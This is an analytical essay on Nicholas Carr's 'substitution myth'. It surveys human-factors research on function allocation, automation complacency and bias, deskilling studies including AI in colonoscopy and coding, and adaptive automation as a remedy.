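# Nicholas Carr on the "substitution myth" and human-centered automation

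## What Carr means by the "substitution myth", and where the idea comes from

The substitution myth is the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people perform with tools and machines and how to design with those people in mind. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, brought it to general readers in *All Can Be Lost* (2013), an essay for The Atlantic, and expanded the argument in his book *The Glass Cage* (2014). He argues that automation changes both the work and the people who do it, and that software should keep those people active and skilled.

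Carr uses "automation" to mean having computers and software do things that people used to do themselves. Jobs and wages are a minor topic in the book. His leading example is the airline pilot, who on a typical passenger flight holds the controls for about three minutes and spends much of the remaining time watching screens and keying in data. Carr argues that the pilot now has a different job, closer to that of a computer operator. He rejects the substitution view, which holds that the autopilot has taken over the steering and left the pilot the same job with less to do.

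### Fitts's list and the division of labor

The founders of human factors wanted to fit technology to people rather than the reverse, as Hancock recounts in *The Human Face of Technology*, a collection of presidential addresses to the field's American society. One of their first problems was function allocation, which means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) trace research on the problem to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report compared people with the machines of the day in eleven short statements.

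| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Keeping large stores of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
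| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many people who used their list. They wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and they named training and the maintenance of skills among the other factors that might affect the choice.

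Researchers have since moved away from assigning each task entirely to a person or a machine. They describe levels of automation, a scale running from full human control to a machine that acts without consulting anyone. A designer can choose a different level for each stage of a task. For example, a system might gather and analyze information by itself but leave the decision to a person. Some researchers have also proposed adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine during use. These schemes are more flexible than the 1951 list, but designers who use them still start with the question of who should do what.

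### Woods, Dekker and the case against "who does what"

David Woods, a human-factors researcher at Ohio State University, thought that question was part of the problem. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) wrote that advocates of new technology repeatedly claim that a machine will take a person's place, the system will otherwise stay the same, and the results will improve. He found that even the more sophisticated versions of this claim share the assumption of Fitts's list that people and machines are interchangeable parts. Woods called this oversimplification a cultural myth because it was so persistent.

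Accounts differ on who coined the phrase. Woods credits a 1999 presidential address, prepared with David Tinapple and issued as a web production. De Winter and Dodou credit a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. Woods contributed to both, and by either date the phrase is more than a decade older than Carr's essay.

Woods describes what happens instead of substitution. New equipment brings new capabilities, but it also ties the parts of a system more closely together and speeds up the work. Some of it is clumsy to use, and workers who still have to meet their goals find workarounds, which hide the difficulty from the designers. When a workaround fails, reviewers blame human error. Managers, meanwhile, use up the gains by asking for more, so any improvement soon leads to faster and more intense work. Woods calls this the law of stretched systems. For example,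 Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's study of the Gulf War found that commanders used equipment meant to ease the operators' burden to demand more of them.

This short conference paper summarizes years of field observation and reports no new measurements. It is good evidence that experienced observers keep seeing the same pattern, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs. Woods's example also doesn't quite fit Carr's concern, because the operators end up with more to do than before, while Carr worries about people who have too little to do. Either outcome contradicts the substitution myth, but a designer would respond to them quite differently.

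In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) turned the observation into an objection to function allocation. A "who does what" list treats work as a quantity that a designer can divide between person and machine. Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, in that it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. So a designer who compares the strengths of person and machine beforehand is comparing abilities that the new machine will change. Updating the list as machines improve does not help, because the objection is to the comparison itself. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

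De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They think it captures the most important regularity in the history of automation, that people automate a function when a machine performs it better and otherwise see no point in doing so. They add that the 1951 report had already noticed problems that researchers rediscovered decades later. But they defend the list as a scientific theory that explains past allocation decisions, and they say outright that it is not meant to guide engineers. Their defense therefore leaves Dekker and Woods's complaint, which is about design, largely unanswered.

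A recent experiment partly supports both sides. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a tool mounted on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface. The task had two parts, positioning the tool and pressing it down, and each participant tried all four ways of dividing them with the robot. Fitts's principle suggests that the person should position and the robot should press. That arrangement led to less damage from working on areas that needed no treatment than the reverse did, and participants found it less physically demanding and less frustrating. So asking who should do what can be useful, at least for a fixed and simple task. But participants also reported much less autonomy when they gave up positioning than when they gave up pressing, which a comparison of abilities alone would miss. The sessions were too short to show any effect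 on skill.

### Whitehead's view and Carr's answer

The best case for handing tasks over to tools comes from the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. About a century before Carr's essay, Whitehead measured the advance of civilization by "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Attention is scarce, and someone who doesn't have to add up a column of figures can think about what the total means. Carr reads into the remark a hierarchy of human activities, in which every task given to a tool lets people move up to work that takes more dexterity, intelligence or breadth of view. On this view, people may lose something at each step, but they gain far more over the long run.

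Carr accepts that history offers plenty of evidence for Whitehead's view. People have been passing chores to tools since the lever, the wheel and the counting bead. In *The Glass Cage* he goes further, writing that automation and mechanization have by and large greatly improved people's circumstances, and that automation, used wisely, can free people from drudgery for more challenging work.

Carr denies that the rule holds everywhere. Whitehead was writing when machines took over distinct, well-defined and repetitive tasks, such as weaving on a steam loom or adding on a mechanical calculator. A computer can carry out a series of coordinated tasks while weighing many variables, and it can do work that until recently was reserved for people, including observing, analyzing, judging and even making decisions. The loom left people more demanding work to move up to, but software can take over that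 work too, so a person who hands over a task may have no better work to move to.

This difference is real, but Carr draws too strong a conclusion from it. He first writes that such software "may leave" the operator in the role of a high-tech clerk, but in the next sentence he drops the "may" and writes that it "ends up narrowing our focus". The comparison with the loom doesn't settle whether people move up to harder work or down to simpler work. That depends on which tasks the software takes, what employers then ask of people, and whether harder work is available.

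A story from Carr's youth shows another difficulty with Whitehead's phrase. When Carr got a driver's license, the only car available at home had a manual gearbox. Carr stalled at every red light, began to get the hang of it after a week or two, and was soon shifting gears without thinking. A later car had an automatic transmission, which felt like a liberation until Carr got bored. Carr had stopped thinking about the gears in both cars, in the manual because practice had made shifting a skill, and in the automatic because the machine did it. Whitehead's phrase covers both cases, but Carr's worry concerns only the automatic.

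### From the tool to the observer

Carr does not set the argument out formally, but its steps are clear enough:

1. A tool takes over a task that a person used to do.
2. When the tool is modern software, it takes over much of the sensing, analysis and judgment along with the routine labor.
3. The person's remaining work changes in kind. It becomes a matter of entering data, monitoring outputs and watching for failures, and the person's role, attitudes and skills change with it.
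4. Attention and trust shift toward the machine. People detect its faults less well than they would if they did the task by hand (automation complacency), or they rely on its advice in place of their own search for and weighing of information (automation bias).
5. The person turns from an actor into an observer. Carr thinks that expertise grows out of effortful practice, so the observer learns less, loses skill, and is less ready to step in when the machine fails.

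For the third step, Carr relies on a sentence from a 2010 article by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who wrote that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing it, and that designers often neither intend nor foresee the changes. They cite an earlier, broad review by Parasuraman and Riley of how people use and misuse automation. This is solid support from leading researchers, but it doesn't establish whether the changes are good or bad, since an unintended effect can still be good. The fourth and fifth steps need separate evidence, which Carr takes from experiments on complacency and studies of deskilling.

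### That work changes, and that it changes for the worse

Carr claims that automation changes the work that remains, and that the change is usually for the worse. The essay tends to treat these two claims as one. Woods, Dekker and Parasuraman all support the first, and a single clear case is enough to refute the belief that automation never changes the remaining work. To show the second, Carr would need to compare gains with losses across many kinds of work and say what counts as a loss.

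Carr applies the phrase "substitution myth" to people who believe both that automation frees them for higher pursuits and that it does not otherwise alter how they think or behave. The phrase makes the difference between these beliefs easy to overlook. The London School of Economics (LSE) review of the book takes the myth to be the idea that offloading chores frees the mind for higher things. That is Whitehead's view, and it does not depend on substitution. Someone who agrees with Whitehead can accept everything Dekker and Woods say and expect automation to transform people's work for the better.

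Some of Carr's reviewers took roughly this position. The Verge's review, *Nicholas Carr makes the case against automation*, grants that every tool fosters some skills and lets others lapse, and judges most of the losses Carr describes to be good trade-offs or fixable shortcomings. Pilots may have less manual skill than before, but flying is far safer. Carr does not dispute the safety record, but his book's main concern, as a review in Public Discourse points out, is what automation does to people's agency, thinking and connection to the world. Two readers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether automation has made flying worse, because one counts only accidents and the other also counts the pilot's mastery of the job.

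In *The Glass Cage*, Carr infers from a 1980s study that people overvalue ease, and so overvalue machines meant to provide it. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to a hundred workers at five Chicago businesses. The pagers beeped at seven random moments a day for a week, and each time the workers recorded what they were doing and how they felt. They were happier and more fulfilled at work than in their free time, yet at work they wished they were doing something else. The study suggests that people are poor judges of what will satisfy them, but it compared work with leisure, not automated work with work done by hand, so it cannot show that software has made anyone's job less satisfying.

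Carr also says that nobody can measure the personal harms of automation, including the erosion of effort, the waning of autonomy and the "subtle deterioration of skill". If he were right, the claim that automation usually makes work worse would be purely a value judgment. But he is too pessimistic, at least about skill. Psychologists can test how well people perform a task, how quickly they notice a fault and how much they remember months later, and Carr's own essay relies on experiments of this kind.

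## Does automation weaken attention and skill?

Carr's argument ends with two claims about people who watch a machine work. The first is that they notice its faults less well than they would if they were controlling it by hand, and the second is that watching makes them lose skill. Psychologists have studied the first since the late 1980s, mostly with simulators, but have much less evidence on the second.

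### How people miss a machine's faults

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They had to do a manual tracking task, manage the fuel and look after the engine gauges at the same time. Software monitored the gauges for them, but it missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, it switched between those rates every ten minutes.

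People whose software had constant reliability caught only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose software varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly every failure, and the software's reliability made no difference.

This last result helps explain why an earlier study found no complacency. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display, some of them with a computer aid that occasionally failed. When the aid failed, those using it did about as well as people working without it. The participants had no other task.

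Malfunctions in the 1993 simulation were also far more common than in a real cockpit, where a system may run for a long time without trouble. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to monitor, and they missed it more often late in the session than early.

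The 1993 experiments compared two kinds of automation, so they do not show that people do worse with automation than by hand. Metzger and Parasuraman made that comparison in 2005 with experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers were better at spotting a conflict between aircraft without an automated aid than with one that missed the conflict. Researchers have found complacency in pilots too. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

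### Overconfidence or divided attention

Carr attributes complacency to "a false sense of security." He says people expect the machine to make no mistakes, so they stop paying close attention. Parasuraman and Manzey instead argue that people shift their attention to the manual tasks that compete for it. The 1993 results fit their account better. Some of the participants who caught only a third of the failures were using software that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so they can hardly have expected it to make no mistakes.

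In the laboratory, complacency appears among people who are busy and largely goes away when they have only the machine to watch. This is a problem for Carr, who worries about pilots with too little to do. But the laboratory sessions lasted only half an hour, and Carr also cites research, going back to the radar operators of the Second World War, which found that people struggle to keep their attention on an unchanging display for longer than that. People may well miss faults both when they are overloaded and when they are bored, but designers who give operators more to do could relieve the boredom and make the overload worse.

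Shifting attention isn't obviously a mistake, either. Someone with two manual tasks and an automated monitor that catches 88% of malfunctions has good reason to look mostly at the manual tasks, since those depend entirely on them. A detection rate alone can't show whether they check the gauges too rarely, because that also depends on how much harm a missed malfunction would do.

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Carr gives the example of radiologists who use software to highlight suspicious areas on mammograms. The highlights usually help, but a radiologist may then look only briefly at the rest of the image and overlook an early tumor. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both individuals and teams make these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevent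 them. Parasuraman and Manzey think that attention plays a central role in both automation bias and complacency, and that the two therefore overlap.

### The "folk model" dispute

Some human-factors researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such a model substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure, that nobody can falsify it, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted the field to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on how people perform.

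Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three related ideas: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload, and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also rejected the charge that these ideas are unfalsifiable. Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, complacency, was not one of the three, so the reply answers their general complaint better than it answers that example.

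The critics are right about some uses of "complacency." If an investigator writes that a pilot missed a warning out of complacency, and the missed warning is the only sign of complacency, the word explains nothing. But the objection doesn't undermine the experiments, because Parasuraman and his co-authors counted how many failures people caught, which is the kind of performance measure Dekker and Hollnagel ask for. The attention account also predicts that the effect will shrink when people have no competing task, which could have turned out to be false. Carr's "false sense of security" is more open to the objection, because he offers no way to tell a person who feels too secure from one who is busy.

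Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since widened their criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the field of human factors has always treated people as unreliable machine parts and their variability as a fault to remove. They think systems work largely because people adapt to conditions the designers didn't foresee. For example, they describe operating-room staff who reconfigured a new monitoring display before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. This gives Carr a different reason to keep people active, since someone who only watches has less chance to adapt.

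### What two crashes can show

Carr opens his essay with two air disasters from 2009. In February, a Continental Connection flight operated by Colgan Air was approaching Buffalo, New York, mostly on autopilot. The control yoke began to shake to warn of a stall, the loss of lift when a plane flies too slowly or too steeply, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain, Marvin Renslow, pulled the yoke back when he should have pushed it forward, and caused the stall. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

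On the night of May 31, ice coated the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the faulty readings caused the autopilot to disengage. The pilot at the controls, Pierre-Cédric Bonin, pulled back on the stick and kept pulling after the stall warning sounded, even after the sensors recovered. The plane fell into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

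In both cases a pilot suddenly received control and did the opposite of what the situation required. This supports the modest claim that a crew can handle such a handover disastrously, but it doesn't show that the pilots had lost a skill. To show that, one would need to know how well they had once recovered from stalls, or how crews with more manual practice respond to the same emergency. Carr himself reports that the American investigators said Renslow's actions were "inconsistent with his training" and showed "startle and confusion". A pilot can be startled with or without years of autopilot use. The airline executive who said the pilots seemed to lack "situational awareness" was restating what had happened, much as Dekker and Hollnagel would predict.

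We also can't tell from two crashes how often handovers go well. Carr argues that the overall decline in crashes hides a new type of accident. He has better support for this in a January 2013 safety alert, in which the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, urged airlines to have their pilots do more manual flying. The alert shows that the regulator took the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure lost skill.

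Automation can also cause accidents for reasons unrelated to rusty skills. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker blame the crashes on secrecy about the software and a lack of training for the new model. The pilots would not have learned about the software from more hours of manual flying in the old model.

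### A puzzle and an audit

Carr explains how automation might damage skill through the generation effect, the finding that people remember words better when they have to call them to mind than when they only read them. He argues that the same holds for learning in general. If so, software that spares people the effort would also deprive them of the knowledge. His main evidence is a puzzle experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen.

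In *The Over-Assisting Interface*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf (2004) had 30 people solve a version of the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle nine times. The players had to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another, using a dish that held at most three, without letting the blue balls outnumber the yellow ones in the dish or either box. For half the players, the program grayed out any button that would make an illegal move. The others could press every button and saw an error message if they broke a rule.

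Carr reports that the players with help progressed faster at first, but that the others then overtook them, planned better and made fewer mistakes. In the 2004 paper, the two groups did not differ significantly in speed or in the number of puzzles solved. After about four puzzles, everybody was solving them quickly and in close to the fewest possible moves. (Carr may be drawing on later work, as the team was already preparing harder versions.) Afterwards, however, all of the unassisted players picked out the puzzle's central rule in a multiple-choice question, compared with 60% of those with help. Both groups did equally well on questions about which move to make next.

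Eight months later, the researchers invited back 14 of the players, seven from each group.

| Test after eight months | Without help originally | With help originally |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first solve the same puzzle | 432 seconds | 778 seconds |
| Average number of solutions to a related puzzle | 4.14 | 1.43 |

These are big differences, and Carr's statement that the unassisted players finished "almost twice as quickly" comes from the first. But times varied so much within each group that the difference in speed is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance which group will do better. The result on the related puzzle is firmer. Once players had solved the original puzzle again, the two groups were equally good at it. A companion paper, *Can more help be worse?* (2004), describes the work as a pilot study with rather abstract material. The result is promising but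 too small to support Carr's general conclusion that automating an activity hampers our ability to turn information into knowledge.

The other study Carr cites, Dowling, Leech and Moroney's *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008), has the advantage of testing professionals, in this case auditors from three international firms. Two of the firms used software that recommended which business risks to include in a client's file. The third used simpler software that left auditors to pick the relevant risks from a list. When the researchers asked the auditors to list the main risks in an industry they knew, without their usual software, those from the third firm listed more relevant risks.

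Carr takes this as a sign that accountants become less capable as their software improves. However, the study compared firms at one point in time rather than following accountants as their software changed. Only one firm was in the low-support group, so any other difference between the firms, such as in hiring or training, could have produced the same result. Dowling and colleagues described their evidence as preliminary.

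Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) read the auditor study as evidence that restrictive software hampers learning early in an accountant's career. On that reading, the auditors had never fully acquired knowledge of risk, so they had not lost it. The puzzle players were beginners too, so neither of Carr's main studies shows an expert getting worse, which is what he fears for pilots. Researchers would have to measure the same people before and after they used a tool to detect a loss of skill, and compare beginners who have the tool with beginners who don't to detect a failure to learn.

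### Experts and learners with AI

Carr extended the argument to AI around the time of *The Glass Cage*. His blog post *A.I. and the new deskilling wave* introduced a newspaper essay arguing that overdependence on software was "sapping the talents of professionals". He called the evidence at the time worrisome. Researchers have since run more direct tests.

The best-known study of a possible loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a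 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

This evidence is closer to Carr's fear than anything in his essay, because these were experts doing their normal work. But the examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. That matters a great deal because, in figures reported by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI, but they could not adjust for everything that might have changed.

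Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be part of the reason. A doctor used to prompts might search the screen less carefully without them but still recognize an adenoma perfectly well. That would be a problem of attention, and it might pass quickly once the doctor noticed it. Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. The published conclusion is consistent with this explanation, since it refers to a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour".

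Other evidence from colonoscopy suggests that AI does not necessarily weaken doctors' skills. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". An AI that repeatedly points out growths may teach doctors to see them. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

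Researchers have studied learning with randomized experiments, which make it much easier to tell what caused the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings several of them together. In one, Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the task significantly faster. The engineers were professionals but new to this library, so the experiment shows that they learned less with the assistant and provides little evidence about whether they lost what they already knew.

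Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result. In their experiment with 211 people, those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test that they took without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's performance while they had it but harmed their later performance without it.

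How people used the AI may account for much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin reviewed screen recordings and found that engineers who stayed mentally engaged tended to learn, while those who delegated the work to the AI tended not to. Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among people who asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

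This fits Carr's view that learning takes effort, and it counts against any claim that AI help must weaken skill. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able to begin with, and might have learned more with any tool.

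## Carr's remedy: human-centered and adaptive automation

Carr wants designers to build software that keeps users active, so that learning doesn't depend on whether each user asks for explanations or finished work. In *Automation Makes Us Dumber*, a 2014 Wall Street Journal essay, he blames the loss of skill on a design philosophy and says automation doesn't have to cause it.

### Two ways to design a machine

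Carr calls this philosophy technology-centered automation. Designers begin with what computers can do and give them as much of the work as possible. People get whatever is left, usually entering data, following templates and watching displays. Carr thinks this starts a vicious cycle in which people who no longer do the hard work lose skill and make more mistakes, and designers react by giving them even less to do.

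In *The Glass Cage*, Carr says designers of human-centered automation should begin with "a careful evaluation of the strengths and limitations of the people" who will use the machine (quoted in Theodore Kinni, *Automation's Adverse Effects*, strategy+business). They should then divide the work to use the computer's speed and precision while keeping people engaged and alert. For example, the software might take over routine functions that the operator has already mastered and give warnings when something unexpected happens.

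Human-centered automation predates Carr's book by more than two decades. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA researcher Charles Billings (1991) defined it as automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives. He started from the rule that the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight. To command, he reasoned, pilots must be involved in the operation, and to be involved they must know what is going on. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which requires it to behave predictably. Since pilots make mistakes too, the automation should also monitor them, and each needs information about the other's intended actions.

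Like Carr, Billings worried about a new kind of accident even though flying was not getting more dangerous overall. Before airline crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check that their aircraft were properly set up for takeoff, and the devices that should have warned them did not work. Designers had meant such warnings to back up the crews' own checks, but after years of reliable service, crews had come to rely on the warnings first.

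Billings wanted to keep pilots in command and make flying safer. He thought that designers should always aim for simplicity, and that a simple enough system might not need automation at all. Carr, however, also wants the work to stay hard enough for people to learn from it.

### Carr's five measures

Carr proposes three measures in the Atlantic essay. Mike Bulajewski, in *What Drives Automation?*, a review of *The Glass Cage*, describes two more.

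| Measure | How it should help |
|---|---|
| Hand control back at frequent but irregular intervals | People who may have to take over at any moment stay alert and keep learning |
| Limit what the software does | People keep some challenging tasks, and remember more because they do them |
| Build practice into the software | Users repeat difficult tasks, which strengthens memory and skill |
| Give tactile feedback | Pilots can feel what the automation is doing instead of only watching a screen |
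| Have software critique a doctor's decision after the doctor makes it | The doctor has to form a judgment before seeing the computer's |

The last measure addresses automation bias directly, because doctors can't rely on advice they haven't yet seen. Carr quotes John Lee of the University of Iowa, who writes that software in the role of critic "has met with much more success" than software that replaces human judgment. But people may take less care when they know something will check their work. Carr reports that people proofread less well when they know a spell-checker, which is this kind of critic, is running. The takeoff warnings that Billings describes seem to have had the same effect.

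Carr speaks of striking a balance but, as the critic Alan Jacobs notes in a review of the book, gives no detailed answer about how much to limit what the software does. Jacobs points out that the first pilots flew without any instruments, not even an altimeter, and that nobody wants airline captains to go back to that.

### How adaptive automation works

One answer is adaptive automation, which changes the division of tasks between person and computer from moment to moment. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) traces the idea to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers found that pilot and computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. They tried to divide the tasks using Fitts's list, grew frustrated, and asked why a task that either could do acceptably should always be assigned to the same one. Inagaki describes the change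 as a move from "who does what" to "who does what and when".

The software first has to detect events, such as an engine failure or the start of a descent, measure how well the person is performing, or estimate workload from the demands of the situation. It can also use signals from the brain, heart and eyes. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, explain that these bodily signals are especially useful in highly automated cockpits, because a pilot who is only monitoring does very little that a computer could score. Researchers record the signals while a person is under, for example, high or low workload, and use the recordings to train a program that continuously estimates the pilot's state.

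Designers next choose a trigger, the condition that causes a task to shift between the person and the machine. This might be a workload estimate above some threshold or a series of missed alarms. They also decide which tasks shift, and whether each does so fully or partially. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu experimentally compared full and partial shifts, using triggers based on performance and on heart rate.

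Finally, either the person or the computer has to make the switch. Researchers call a system adaptive if the computer can do this itself, and adaptable if only the person can.

Carr justifies shifting tasks in both directions with the Yerkes-Dodson curve, named after the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. MIT Technology Review's *Love of Labor* (2014) calls it the centerpiece of his argument. The curve plots performance against stimulation and is shaped like an upside-down U. People with too little stimulation become lethargic, people with too much feel panicked and overloaded, and people in between perform best. So the software should take work away from people who are overstimulated and give more to people who are understimulated.

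Suppose an airliner is descending in bad weather when the air traffic controller changes the runway. The pilot is flying by hand, reprogramming the flight computer and answering the radio. The workload estimate crosses its threshold, so the software takes control of altitude and notifies the pilot, who keeps control of direction. On another day, the same pilot is three hours into an ocean crossing, with the autopilot controlling both altitude and direction. The signals suggest the pilot's attention is fading, so the software hands back control of direction for ten minutes.

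The quiet phase fits Carr's argument, but the busy phase is harder to reconcile with it, because adaptive automation takes work away when it is most difficult. A pilot who always gets help in a hard descent gets less practice at hard descents. The software also leaves the pilot with several manual tasks and an automated one, as in the 1993 experiment in which people missed most of the machine's failures. A designer who cared mainly about skill might let the pilot struggle in a simulator and provide help only in the air.

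### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual control reduces complacency. The set-up was similar to the 1993 experiment, with software monitoring the engines over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been missing too many failures did so. In the control groups, the software monitored the engines throughout.

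All the groups were poor at catching the software's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the software was again doing the task.

This is good evidence that a short return to manual control can improve monitoring, at least for the rest of an experiment. It is weaker evidence for Carr's proposal, because he calls for frequent handovers at irregular intervals and these participants had at most one. Carr thinks people stay alert because they might have to take over at any moment. The participants may instead have improved because working by hand reminded them what a failure looked like. If so, a fixed schedule might work just as well.

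In David Kaber and Mica Endsley's 2004 study, people had to control a changing situation. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports that how much they got done on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation, but that periods of adaptive automation significantly improved their performance on a secondary monitoring task. Johnson suggests that the automation freed people at the right moments to notice events they would otherwise have missed.

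Johnson's own paper is a meta-analysis of 35 experiments from 2000 to 2025. The experiments compared adaptive automation, including systems in which the user made the switch, with fixed automation or manual work. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

| Outcome | Approximate average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
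| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Better safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Greater trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

An effect of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it. Systems triggered by the person's state produced the largest gains, followed by those triggered by events. Systems triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent effects, and some people worried that the computer would take over whenever they faltered.

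These results are encouraging for designers but don't quite answer Carr's question. The averages mix comparisons with fixed automation and with manual work, and only comparisons with fixed automation can show that shifting tasks back and forth helps. The largest effect is on workload, but the people Carr describes as observers already have too little to do, and a few participants said they were bored when the system did so much. Above all, none of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation.

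### Doubts from the control room

Adaptive automation is supposed to relieve a trade-off that Linda Onnasch and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies: more automation improved routine performance but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this pattern holds in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students. They compared those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Most of the correlations between automation and performance, workload or awareness were zero, and the nuclear operators were more aware of the situation when they had more automation.

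If the trade-off doesn't affect professionals, they have less need of a remedy for it. But there were only five studies, and few measured how people coped with a failure. The scoring method also ranked conditions by statistical significance, so a zero may only mean a study was too small to detect a difference. Metzger and Parasuraman's study scored zero on every measure, even though its air traffic controllers did worse with a faulty aid than without one. And a simulator experiment can't show how years of watching a screen affect someone's skill.

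Christopher Wickens, who also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, accepts that the trade-off is not inevitable. In the article by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens suggests that clear displays and training to "expect the unexpected" may protect people when automation fails. That gives some support to Carr's call for better feedback, which designers could provide without reassigning any tasks.

### Does it still treat tasks as interchangeable parts?

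Adaptive automation looks open to the objection that Dekker and Woods made to Fitts's list. The designer still divides the work into separate tasks and assigns them to the person or the machine, but the assignments change more often. Someone who rejects the substitution myth could say that Carr's remedy still relies on it.

The best reply is that adaptive automation doesn't depend on the myth. Parasuraman and his co-authors gave people the engine task for ten minutes because they expected it to change how people monitored the engines afterwards. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites the same experiment as evidence that people cannot simply forget a task once a machine does it. Designers can therefore move tasks between people and machines while expecting each move to affect the rest of the work.

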